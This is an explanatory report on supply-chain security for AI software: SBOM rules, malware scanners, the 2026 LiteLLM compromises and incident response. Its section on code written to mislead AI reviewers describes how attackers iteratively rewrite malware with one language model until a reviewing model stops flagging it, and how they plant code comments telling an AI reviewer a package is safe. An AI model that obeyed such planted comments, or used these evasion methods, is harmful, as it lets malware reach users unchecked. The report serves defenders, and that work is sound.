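The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to makers of hardware and software products sold in the EU, but exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Under the act as adopted, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 11, 2026. Most other duties, including producing a software bill of materials (SBOM), start on December 11, 2027. The SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format and forms part of the product's technical documentation, but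 makers don't have to publish it.

The legal minimum, which covers only top-level dependencies, is low for AI software. A company whose product uses DSPy could comply by listing DSPy and leaving out LiteLLM, but its SBOM would be no help in an attack on LiteLLM. The 2021 American guidance had the same limit, which CISA and its partners removed in 2026. Their 2026 document creates no new legal duties, but a customer can write its terms into a contract.

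CISA held in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). CISA's 2026 document adds no fields for them and refers readers to the G7's work. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a first outline, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in June 2025 and worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026.

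Guidelines from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sort the information in a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI systems into seven groups, covering the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The recommended fields for each model include its name, version, producer, hash and lineage, such as the older model that developers fine-tuned to make it. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the dataset fields cover the data's origin and sensitivity. These additions supplement an ordinary SBOM, which is still the part that would reveal a compromised package.

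An organisation can complete the model fields most easily for a model it runs itself, because it has the files and can compute their hashes. A company that uses an outside provider's model through LiteLLM never receives the weights, so it has to mark the hash as unknown. It can still record the provider's name for the model and list the provider's service among the system's external connections. If the provider changes the model without changing its name, the inventory will stay the same.

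## Scanning packages for known flaws and malware

Some package scanners compare package names and versions with published warnings, so they can detect a problem only after somebody has reported it. Others examine the package's contents and try to recognise malicious code that nobody has reported yet.

### Matching versions against advisories

The Python community's warning about the March attack on LiteLLM has the number PYSEC-2026-2. The machine-readable copy, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), names the registry, the package and the two affected versions. A scanner uses it like this:

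1. It reads package names and exact versions from a lock file, an SBOM or an installed environment.
2. It looks up every advisory for `litellm` on PyPI.
3. It compares the installed version with the versions in each advisory.
4. It reports a match for 1.82.8 and nothing for 1.82.6.

The scanner doesn't open the package. It also doesn't match LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malicious release from October, to advisory PYSEC-2026-2, because that advisory lists only versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

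Matching also has to wait for someone to write the advisory. In March that took hours, and some databases were much slower than others:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 24, 10:39 | Attackers upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 |
| March 24, 10:52 | Attackers upload 1.82.8 |
| March 24, 11:15 | An automated OpenSSF system flags 1.82.8 |
| March 24, about 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |
| March 24, 16:15 | PYSEC-2026-2 appears |
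| March 25, 14:25 | GitHub publishes its own advisory |
| March 26, 09:50 | The 11:15 finding reaches OpenSSF's public malware database |

The first advisory came three hours after the quarantine, so matching packages against advisories could not have prevented any of the 119,000 downloads from PyPI. It could still find machines that had already installed the malware, or block installs from a company's private copy. A scanner that relied on GitHub's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) reproduces, would not have detected the malware until the next day.

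The finding at 11:15 on March 24 came 43 minutes before the first user report to PyPI. If PyPI had quarantined LiteLLM then, it would have prevented about 90,000 downloads, based on the average download rate during the attack. According to the timestamps in OSV's record, the finding took almost two days to reach the malware database. The record gives the time of the finding as its publication time, which makes the warning look much faster than it was.

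OpenSSF publishes its malware reports in the same format as advisories about accidental flaws, so existing scanners can read both. But not every advisory has a severity score. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) describes an accidental flaw in LiteLLM that let any logged-in user change the gateway's configuration, and gives it a score of 8.7 out of 10. PYSEC-2026-2 has no score, so a team that hides everything below "high" should check how its scanner treats unscored advisories.

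The version list in an advisory can be more reliable than the description. According to PYSEC-2026-2, the malicious code ran when a program imported any part of LiteLLM. But version 1.82.8 contained a startup file that ran whenever Python started. Someone relying on the description could wrongly conclude that a machine was safe because nobody had imported the package.

### Rules, names and source code

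The simplest malware detectors search a package for patterns common in malware, such as code that decodes hidden text and then runs it. GuardDog, a widely used tool, works this way. These detectors can flag legitimate packages by mistake, because legitimate packages also run other programs and download files.

*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) tested the scanner GuardDog on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless PyPI packages. GuardDog detected 85% of the malicious packages but also flagged 206 (8%) of the harmless ones, some of which had only started a compiler or downloaded an ordinary file. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) limited GuardDog to a 1% false-alarm rate on a different collection of packages, and the scanner then detected less than 7% of the malware. A detection rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

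Such rules are especially hard to apply to AI packages. LiteLLM normally reads secret keys and sends data to outside servers, so a rule against doing both would flag every version. A narrower rule could flag a startup file in a package that has never had one. Startup files have legitimate uses, such as telling Python where to find code, but this rule would have flagged LiteLLM 1.82.8 and given a reviewer one file to read.

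Other detectors use metadata, such as a package's name, description and publisher. PyPI now checks whether a new project's name resembles that of an existing package (PyPI, 2025). A compromised release passes that check, and the rest of its metadata looks safe too, because it comes from the real owner's account and the package has years of history.

Comparing a package with its public source, as researchers did with LiteLLM 1.107.0, suits compromised releases better. A reviewer can skip the legitimate code that matches, which leaves much less to read. Comparing a release with the previous one also reduces the reading, and it works even when the attacker has changed the public source. But a busy project changes a lot between versions, so a reviewer may still have to read thousands of new lines.

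### Running the package in isolation

A detector can also install and run a package on an isolated machine, called a sandbox, and record what it does. Disguising the code doesn't help an attacker much here, because the code still has to connect to a server or read a password file. OpenSSF's system flagged LiteLLM 1.82.8 because it ran commands associated with malware.

The same system's entry covers version 1.82.8 but not 1.82.7, probably because the payload in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. A sandbox that installs and imports a package but never starts the gateway would have recorded nothing unusual.

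Attackers can exploit this with a payload that checks what kind of machine it is on, or with one that only arrives later, like the one in `mistralai`.

*LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested HERCULE, a tool that monitors packages during installation. HERCULE detected 91% of the malicious packages. The paper's other figures imply that HERCULE also flagged about 13% of the harmless ones.

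### Machine learning and language models

Machine-learning detectors learn from packages that people have labelled malicious or harmless. Montaruli and colleagues' detector counts the uses of 215 security-related functions and looks for suspicious sequences, such as collecting details about the computer and then connecting to the internet. It also measures how much of the text looks encoded. It combines these measures into a score, and the user sets the score that triggers an alarm.

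Three other systems use language models in different ways:

- **CHASE** divides the work between AI agents. One plans the investigation, one decodes hidden text, and one looks up suspicious web addresses.
- **Gao and colleagues' detector** has a language model describe each function in a package. A second model then examines how the functions call one another.
- **IntelGuard**, from Guo, Xu and Song (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, searches a knowledge base built from more than 8,000 security reports for similar malware, and a language model then judges whether the package's behaviour fits its purpose.

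| Test | Packages | Malware detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montaruli and colleagues, benchmark | 3,190 malicious, 3,368 harmless | 95.3% | 1% |
| Montaruli and colleagues, live PyPI releases | 216 malicious among about 92,000 | 83.3% | 0.85% |
| CHASE | 500 malicious, 2,500 harmless | 98.4% | 0.08% |
| Gao and colleagues | 2,134 malicious, about as many harmless | 98.7% | about 4.5% |
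| IntelGuard | 4,027 in total | 99% accuracy overall | 0.5% |

The live test is the most informative because it covers everything published with source code over 37 days in spring 2025. Montaruli and colleagues had also run an earlier version for 80 days in late 2024. That version detected 95% of the malware in the benchmark but only 69% on PyPI. Retraining it on the 2024 releases helped it reach 83% in 2025. The other systems' detection rates may fall similarly outside their test collections. Even 83% may be too high, because undiscovered malware counts as harmless.

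CHASE has by far the lowest false-alarm rate, but that rate is based on two false alarms in 2,475 completed checks, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. In one of them, CHASE flagged a package that ran the contents of a file to find its own version number. This is poor practice but not an attack, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

CHASE is also fast enough to be practical. It took about four and a half minutes per package but checked ten at a time on one graphics processor. That is about 3,200 packages a day, more than the roughly 2,500 daily releases in Montaruli and colleagues' live test. Toda and Mori suggest using it only on packages that a faster scanner has flagged, which would leave spare capacity for days with more releases.

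Asking a language model directly gives much less consistent results. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with five styles of prompt in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*. The models rarely missed malware, but in 51% of the combinations tested, more than half of the alarms were false. Adding a few examples to the prompt cut the average score from 0.74 to 0.23, where 1 means no missed malware and no false alarms.

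GPT-4.1 scored almost perfectly, but this part of the study used only ten malicious files. Even a model that detects all ten could have a true detection rate as low as 69%.

A model can also miss malware in larger packages if it can't read all the code at once. In Gao and colleagues' tests, one small model, Qwen3-14b, detected 92% of malicious packages with less than 5 kilobytes of Python code but only 58% of larger ones. The researchers had to cut the text to fit, which sometimes removed the malicious part.

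The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in these studies, so the results probably underestimate what AI reviewers can do now. In March, Claude helped Callum McMahon confirm that a file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 was malicious, in a conversation quoted in *26th March 2026* (Willison, 2026). However, McMahon's laptop had just crashed and he already suspected something was wrong. Finding the same file among thousands of ordinary releases is harder.

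### Malicious code in established packages

Montaruli, Toda, Gao, Ryan and their colleagues give no separate detection rate for malicious code inserted into established packages. Guo and colleagues' headline results don't include one either. Most malicious packages on PyPI were malicious from the start, so a detector can score well overall and still miss attacks like those on LiteLLM.

Packages that are malicious from the start are often tiny. Half of Ryan and colleagues' malicious samples had 36 lines of code or fewer, and the researchers chose harmless packages of no more than 260 lines to match. In a large package, by contrast, the payload may be a tiny part of the code, surrounded by legitimate network connections and password handling. Researchers have begun to examine this problem, and Ryan and colleagues cite a study of language models and malicious updates to npm packages.

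CHASE reads only a package's installation script, its main import file and the Python files that the import file loads. The payload in LiteLLM 1.82.7 was in the gateway's code, and in 1.82.8 it was also in a startup file. In October the attacker put three malicious files outside LiteLLM's own folder. As tested, CHASE would probably not have opened any of these files.

Toda and Mori chose this scope because an earlier study found that 87.6% of malicious packages ran their payload on installation or import. Attackers may have changed their methods since then. In the live PyPI test, 41% of the malicious packages that Montaruli and colleagues examined had their harmful code in other files. CHASE would still read some of those files because the import file loads them.

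Montaruli and colleagues came closest to a realistic test by monitoring 584 packages used by a multinational software company. Over 37 days, those packages had 1,596 releases, and the detector raised 46 false alarms, a rate of 2.9%. The same setting produced a rate of 10% on PyPI as a whole, so established packages seem to cause fewer false alarms. But nobody attacked any of the 584 packages during the test, so it couldn't show whether the detector would detect an attack. The 80-day test in 2024 covered the dates of the Ultralytics attack, but its results are totals and don't show how the detector classified the Ultralytics releases.

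Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* claims that the company's tools blocked both March releases of LiteLLM within seconds. If so, automated detection can work on this kind of attack. Customers would also need to know how many harmless releases the tools block.

Automated reviews can also fail on a well-known case. OSV's record for LiteLLM includes a report on version 1.107.0 from Amazon's scanning service, Amazon Inspector, added eight days after the October attack. The report found no stolen credentials and no backdoor, and described the startup files as harmless, although the same record lists the hash of the malicious startup file.

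### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects a day, so a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag seven or eight of them daily. It would flag fewer on quieter days. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports a range of 8,000 to 24,000 new projects a month, or roughly 270 to 800 a day.

Checking only new projects would also miss every compromised release of an existing one. Montaruli and colleagues' live test covered both. With the detector set to allow at most 1% false alarms, an average day looked like this:

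1. People published about 2,500 releases, of which about six were malicious.
2. The detector found 83% of the malicious ones, or about five.
3. It also flagged 0.85% of the harmless ones, or about 21.
4. A reviewer therefore had 26 alerts to check, and only 19% of them were real.

Most alerts are false because harmless releases outnumber malicious ones by more than 400 to one. A higher alert threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more malware. The table shows the results for all 37 days, with review times based on one minute per alert.

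| False-alarm limit | Malware detected (of 216) | False alarms | Share of alerts that were real | Review time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2% | 29 hours |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% | 3 hours |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% | 33 minutes |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 69% | 21 minutes |

PyPI introduced automatic malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms. Its maintainers told researchers that they could spend about 20 minutes a week on this work. Montaruli and colleagues conclude that the 0.1% setting would fit within that limit, since checking the false alarms takes about 15 minutes a week. But a reviewer can't tell which alarms are false without checking them all, which takes 33 minutes a week.

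PyPI now has a full-time safety engineer, who might reasonably spend three hours a week reviewing alerts to find almost twice as much malware. That estimate assumes one minute per alert, which is optimistic for a package as large as LiteLLM.

An alert is much less likely to be a real attack when only compromised releases are counted. Suppose attackers compromise 100 releases of established Python packages in a year, out of roughly 900,000 releases in total. Even a detector that found all 100 would raise about 9,000 false alarms if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless releases, or 90 for every real attack.

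A company has an easier job than PyPI because it only needs to check the packages it uses. The multinational in Montaruli and colleagues' paper would have had about one false alarm a day. A false alarm also disrupts a company less, since it can keep using the previous version while somebody checks the new one. If PyPI wrongly blocks a popular package, it interrupts work for everyone who installs that package.

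### How PyPI handles malware reports

PyPI relies mainly on people to report malware. It used to ask them to send an email. Now any logged-in user can report a project through a form on the project's page, and selected security researchers can send reports directly from their own systems.

PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, about five or six a day. It dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. Its response to LiteLLM in March was quick by that standard, taking 1 hour 12 minutes from the first report. The 1% setting in the table would add 26 alerts a day, nearly five times the current number of reports.

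Until 2024, PyPI's administrators could do little about a suspect project except delete it, which was very hard to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a less drastic option. When an administrator quarantines a project, PyPI removes it from the index that installers read. The owner can't change the project during quarantine, but researchers can still see its status. The administrator can later restore or delete the project.

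PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and cleared only one. That project contained disguised code, which PyPI forbids, and the owner fixed it. The low error rate suggests that people were reporting fairly obvious malware.

PyPI quarantines whole projects. It considered blocking single releases but postponed the idea because most malicious projects have only one. Quarantining a package like LiteLLM stops new users from installing the malicious version, but it also blocks all the clean ones. PyPI now includes a project's quarantine status in the data that installers and private copies of the registry can read. A company with a private copy should check this status, because its own server may otherwise keep distributing the malicious files.

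PyPI also planned an automatic quarantine for times when no administrator is available. Its 2024 proposal required reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one ordinary user. The 13 user reports about LiteLLM would not have been enough on their own, because the proposal counted at most one ordinary report. Without this limit, an attacker could use fake accounts to block an honest package. In March, automated accounts flooded LiteLLM's GitHub page with spam.

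The automatic system was working by the time attackers compromised Telnyx later that month. It quarantined the package 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, slower than the response to LiteLLM. Automation removes the wait for an administrator, but the system still can't act until enough trusted people have looked at the package.

### Risks of the scanner itself

A security scanner can give attackers a way in if it runs next to publishing credentials, as the Trivy attack showed. The scanner should run in a separate job, and at a fixed version so that a hijacked update doesn't run automatically.

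Sandboxes need similar care because their purpose is to run malware. A sandbox should hold no real passwords and have no route to the company's other machines. Some investigations also require internet access. CHASE's agents, for example, download files from addresses they find in a package. The attacker controls the servers at those addresses and may recognise the request, send back a harmless file and learn that somebody is investigating.

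### Code written to mislead AI reviewers

Attackers can also test their malware against a detector and keep changing it until it goes undetected. Montaruli and colleagues simulated this with changes that left the malware working, such as encoding web addresses, renaming functions and adding useless code. Their detector's success rate fell from 95% to 24%.

They then retrained the detector on some of the altered packages, which raised its detection rate on newly altered ones to 87%. Retraining made little difference on real PyPI releases, where the retrained detector found 246 malicious packages instead of 242. Only about a quarter of the malware that their detectors found in 2024 used any of these disguises, and attackers have less reason to use them while simpler malware still works.

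Language models have a different weakness because they judge code by its apparent purpose. *Lexo* (2025) describes tests in which GPT-5 mini received malicious packages and had to rewrite them without the harmful parts. In one attack, the malicious code downloaded more code from a web address. The model treated the download as normal, since many legitimate programs download files and nothing else in the package suggested an attack.

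*Lexo* also describes a way to disguise malware from a language model that reviews code. The attacker asks a second language model to "improve" the malware by adding error handling and safety checks without changing what it does, and repeats this until the reviewing model no longer classifies the code as malicious. In one example, the second model added careful error handling to malicious code that read a private file.

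An attacker can also use a comment in the code to tell an AI reviewer that the package is safe. Removing comments before the review prevents this trick, but it doesn't help with code made to look well written. For that, a reviewer can ask whether the package needs to do what the code does. A package that adds spaces to text has no reason to read private files, however good its error handling is. The question is harder to answer for LiteLLM, which needs both secret keys and internet access.

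## Responding to a compromised package

By the time an organisation hears about a compromised release, the payload has usually run on its machines. The organisation has to stop further theft and make the stolen credentials useless, without giving the attacker new ones to steal:

1. Get the affected versions and the exposure window from the registry or the project, so that everyone searches for the same thing.
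2. Find every machine and container that installed one of those versions. Include temporary machines that no longer exist, because credentials copied from them may still work.
3. Disconnect the affected machines from the network but leave them running. This cuts off the attacker and preserves evidence that a restart would erase.
4. Copy the disk, the list of running programs and the logs. Cleaning up first would destroy the record of what the payload did.
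5. Revoke every credential the machines could reach, working from a clean computer.
6. Remove leftover startup files and background programs or, better, rebuild the machine from scratch.
7. Put new credentials on the rebuilt machine only, because an infected one would leak them again.

Responders should disconnect an affected machine before revoking credentials, because malware may react to the revocation. The August npm worm included a watcher that did this when someone revoked a stolen GitHub token. Disconnecting takes minutes, but copying a disk can take hours, and revoking credentials shouldn't wait for the copy. In October, the LiteLLM attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins within hours, as Martin reported.

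### How Callum McMahon confirmed the March malware

After LiteLLM 1.82.8 crashed his laptop in March, Callum McMahon investigated with Claude and later published the conversation. In the part Willison quoted, Claude downloaded a fresh copy of the release in an isolated container, found the malicious startup file and told McMahon to report it to PyPI's security team immediately. PyPI received its first report about an hour after McMahon's laptop downloaded the release. McMahon's employer, FutureSearch (2026), says it sent that report.

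Using a fresh copy was good practice because it showed that the file came from PyPI and not from something else on the laptop, so everyone else installing LiteLLM was at risk too. A container with no passwords also gives a payload little to steal.

Running an AI assistant on the infected machine is riskier. Many of the commands it uses start Python, which would run this payload again. The assistant's login may be among the stolen credentials, since the October malware collected logins for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*. It is safer to copy the suspect file to another computer and let the assistant read it there.

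FutureSearch's first public notice named only version 1.82.8, and the company added 1.82.7 at 12:30. Anyone who searched only for 1.82.8 could have missed an infected machine. By 13:03, the owner's account had closed the spam-filled GitHub discussion. Responders should therefore check the registry and the original notice again several times on the first day. In October, LiteLLM's early updates were wrong about how the attacker got in but right about the affected version and the exposure windows.

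### Searching without starting Python

In its March notice, LiteLLM told users to check their version with `pip show litellm`, and a responder's checklist on HackerNoon starts with the same command. But running pip on a machine with version 1.82.8 would set off the payload again.

LiteLLM's October guidance was better. According to Cornelißen, it advised users not to start by running `pip install` in a suspect environment, and suggested searching the disk for a folder called `litellm-1.107.0.dist-info` and for the files `cook.pth` and `sitecustomize.py`. A `sitecustomize.py` file may be legitimate, because Python lets administrators create their own. According to Singh, the malicious one was 25,509 bytes long.

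The search also has to cover the right folders. LiteLLM's March notice gave a command that searched only the system folder for Python 3.13. It would miss packages installed in virtual environments, the separate per-project folders that most projects use. Comet searched the user's whole home folder, and the HackerNoon checklist covers the entire disk, which is slower but less likely to miss a copy.

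Removing the October malware by hand means deleting the three files and Python's compiled copies of them, then stopping the background program. That program could download and run whatever its operator chose. GitHub has since removed the account the program got its instructions from, but a machine that was online before then may have received files that aren't on the published list.

Rebuilding removes this uncertainty. Comet advises deleting and recreating the virtual environment instead of downgrading LiteLLM. That isn't enough to remove the March malware, which also installed a service outside the environment. Rebuilding a server from a standard image can take minutes. Wiping a developer's laptop takes most of a working day, but is worth doing if the laptop had access to production systems.

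### Revoking and replacing credentials

Issuing a new credential doesn't disable the old one. A developer can create a new SSH key in seconds, but the stolen one keeps working until somebody removes it from every server that accepts it. Amazon lets a user have two access keys at once so that a company can switch keys without an interruption, and both work until someone deletes one. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a key that staff had marked for revocation but never revoked.

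Revoking the stolen credential may not be enough either, because the attacker may have used it to get others, as the October attacker did in Wang's account. Responders should look for accounts, keys and automated workflows created since the infection, and remove any that nobody recognises.

The organisation also has to work out what the machine could reach. Willison (2026) provides a useful checklist of the files that the March malware searched for. They include saved logins for npm, several databases and Vault, a program that stores a company's other secrets. They also include the user's command history, which people tend to forget. A password once typed as part of a command may still be there years later.

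Keys can end up in logs too. In an unrelated incident report from March, LiteLLM said that its gateway could copy API keys in readable form into its spending records and traces when a company used certain custom filters.

LiteLLM's notices say what to replace but give no order. A sensible one depends on how much damage each credential could do:

- Tokens that can publish packages or change a release pipeline come first, because an attacker can use them to infect other organisations.
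- Administrator logins for cloud accounts and secret stores are nearly as urgent, since each one opens many other systems.
- Keys for model providers should follow within hours, before criminals run up large bills with them.
- Passwords for systems that only the internal network can reach can usually wait until later the same day, once the infected machines are offline.

### A build server that installed LiteLLM 1.107.0

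Suppose a company keeps a build server running on Amazon's cloud. At 12:00 UTC on October 21, 2026, a job installed LiteLLM without specifying a version and got 1.107.0, which had been on PyPI for 20 minutes. When the job started Python to run its tests, the malware in the package ran too. Blanco (2026), in *LiteLLM paquete malicioso v1.107.0*, describes a similar hypothetical server and points out that such machines often hold deployment tokens and have broad cloud permissions.

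The table lists what this server held. The database entry is there because the company tests its own LiteLLM gateway on the server.

| What the server held | What the company must do | Where misuse would show |
|---|---|---|
| A role in the company's Amazon account | Cancel the role's current sessions | CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log: use of the role from outside the server |
| A GitHub token | Revoke it and issue one limited to this job | GitHub's audit log: new workflows, changed approval rules |
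| A PyPI publishing token | Revoke it and switch to Trusted Publishing | The package's release history: versions nobody planned |
| The address and password of the gateway's database | Change the password, every provider key in the database, and the gateway's master key and user keys | Database login records, and the providers' usage and billing pages |
| An SSH key for deploying software | Remove it from every server that accepts it | Login records on those servers |
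| Secrets belonging to other jobs running at the time | Replace each one | Logs of the service that each secret opens |

When the October malware found the database password, it also copied the model-provider keys from the gateway's tables. Changing the password keeps the attacker out of the database but doesn't invalidate the keys already copied.

Unlike the other credentials, the Amazon role has no stored password. Amazon gives the server temporary credentials and keeps renewing them. A stolen set works until it expires, which can take hours. An administrator can block a stolen set sooner with a rule that rejects all sessions opened before a chosen time. If the server is still online at that time, the malware can collect a new set.

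For AWS, LiteLLM recommends searching CloudTrail for calls to `GetCallerIdentity` around the time of the installation. The call returns the account that a credential belongs to, and the malware used it to check that stolen credentials worked. Many ordinary tools make the same call, so a single entry around that time is only a reason to look further. Use of the server's role from an unfamiliar address outside the company's cloud is much stronger evidence of compromise, as is any connection to `litellm.dev`, the look-alike domain that received the stolen data.

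The company has little time to respond. PyPI blocked the release at 13:23, but this didn't protect a server that had already installed it. If somebody replaced the GitHub token at 14:30 without rebuilding the server, the malware could steal the new token the next time a job started Python. By about 16:10, roughly four hours after the installation, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials.

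The company still has to replace every credential in the table even if it finds no evidence of theft in its logs. According to Cornelißen, LiteLLM advises anyone whose machine had internet access to assume that the data got out, and warns that restarting a container or clearing its temporary files can erase the evidence. If the company uses a temporary build machine that deletes itself after each job, it doesn't have to isolate or rebuild the machine, but it would still need to replace the credentials.

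### Copies that remain after the registry removes a release

PyPI and Docker Hub can remove only the copies they host, so a user's local cache may still supply the bad release. FutureSearch told users to check uv's cache for the March malware and empty their package caches. Users can delete the cache folder directly to avoid starting Python.

The compromised release also needs to be removed from a company's internal copy of PyPI. The administrator should first save the request log, which may be the only list of machines that installed the release. They should then delete the release's files and block its version number, so that another internal server can't bring it back.

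A server can keep running a malicious container image even after the image's tag points to a clean one. LiteLLM's `main-stable` tag pointed to a malicious image until 14:20 on October 21 and to a clean one after that. By default, Kubernetes downloads an image tagged `latest` every time it starts a container, but for other tags it reuses any copy already on the machine. A server that downloaded `main-stable` at 13:00 that day could therefore have kept restarting the malicious image for weeks.

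The published image digest helps to find these copies, but it identifies only LiteLLM's main image. Two other images on GitHub's container registry, `litellm-database` and `litellm-non_root`, carried the same malware. An image that a company built itself during the exposure window would also have its own digest, so the company has to search inside it for the malicious files. The HackerNoon responder adds that one layer of a container image may have installed LiteLLM and a later layer removed it. The finished image would then look clean, even though the malware may have run on the machine that built it.

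LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* recommends requesting images by digest, but this works only if the digest comes from a clean image. Someone who looked up the digest of `main-stable` at 13:00 on October 21 would have pinned the malicious image.

### When the victim publishes packages

An organisation that publishes packages has to ask whether the attacker used its credentials to infect anyone else. LiteLLM did this after the March attack. It says that it audited every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, with three checks on each:

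1. It downloaded the published file and computed its hash.
2. It searched the file for known signs of the March malware.
3. It compared the contents with the matching version of the source code on GitHub.

All the releases passed. Because these checks could miss malicious code in the source itself, LiteLLM also reviewed its main branch.

LiteLLM's town hall update describes a review of the last 20 versions with the security company Veria Labs. The published results are consistent with this, listing 20 PyPI releases and 20 Docker images. The Docker list goes back to 1.78.0, but the PyPI list goes back only to 1.81.3, so users of older PyPI releases had no published result to rely on.

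LiteLLM brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, and replaced its authorised maintainers. PyPI helped the maintainers of LiteLLM and Telnyx replace their tokens and remove the malicious releases (PyPI, 2026). Small projects can ask for this help too, and should do so early, because the registry can block a release while the maintainers are still working out what happened.

In October, LiteLLM removed almost everyone from its GitHub organisation. This stopped its engineers from working, but it was much faster than finding out which accounts were safe.

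### What a small team can prepare

The most useful preparation is a one-page list of the credentials on each build machine, with instructions for revoking each one and the names of two people who can do it. In October, LiteLLM was slow to remove its malicious Docker images because it had to wake the people with access. Even a team of three, which can't have someone awake at all hours, can make sure no important login depends on one person's phone.

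It also helps to practise revoking keys. People often put off revoking a key because they don't know what depends on it. A team can find out before an incident by revoking one ordinary key every few months and seeing what stops working.

An alert about changes to release rules also takes little to set up. According to Blanco, LiteLLM's release repository rejected an unauthorised change at 10:08:29 UTC on October 21, and five seconds later the attacker forced it through with a more powerful account. The malicious package reached PyPI 91 minutes after that. The change was forced through just after 3 a.m. in California, so an email would probably have gone unread, but a phone alarm might have given somebody time to stop the release.

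Teams should also store logs somewhere other than the build machine, and for longer than the 90 days that GitHub and Amazon keep them by default. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends running a private copy of the registry that offers only approved packages. A private registry makes it easier to block a compromised package and search for it, but somebody has to approve every update. A very small team would probably benefit more from a cooldown on new releases and disposable build machines, which need little attention once they are set up.

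### How official guidance compares

NIST, the US standards agency, revised its guidance on incident response in April 2025. The guidance covers all kinds of incidents and leaves the technical steps to other documents, so a team facing a malicious package needs more specific instructions.

In September 2025, CISA issued an alert about the first Shai-Hulud worm. It told organisations to check their lock files, including for transitive dependencies, search caches and internal package stores for the affected versions, and replace all developer credentials immediately. Most of this would have been good advice for LiteLLM's users in 2026. However, "developer credentials" was too narrow, because much of what the 2026 malware took belonged to servers, databases and cloud roles.

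NHS England (2026) had an alert about the March attack online by the following afternoon. It told health organisations to look for the two malicious versions, remove anything the malware had left running and replace every secret that an affected device could access. That wording is better than CISA's because it covers secrets the device could fetch as well as those stored on it. Affected organisations also had to report to the NHS security centre at once by phone or email.

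The alert refers readers to a security company's page for the technical steps, and its own steps don't mention isolating the machine, keeping evidence or searching old build logs. An organisation that checked only its running machines could have missed a build server that had already been deleted automatically.

CISA's 2025 alert also recommended blocking connections to webhook.site, which the worm had used to collect stolen data. Companies that still had the block in November 2026 would have been protected when the malicious versions of Microsoft's `agent-framework` tried to send data there. The block would not have affected the October LiteLLM malware, which used a domain only eight days old.
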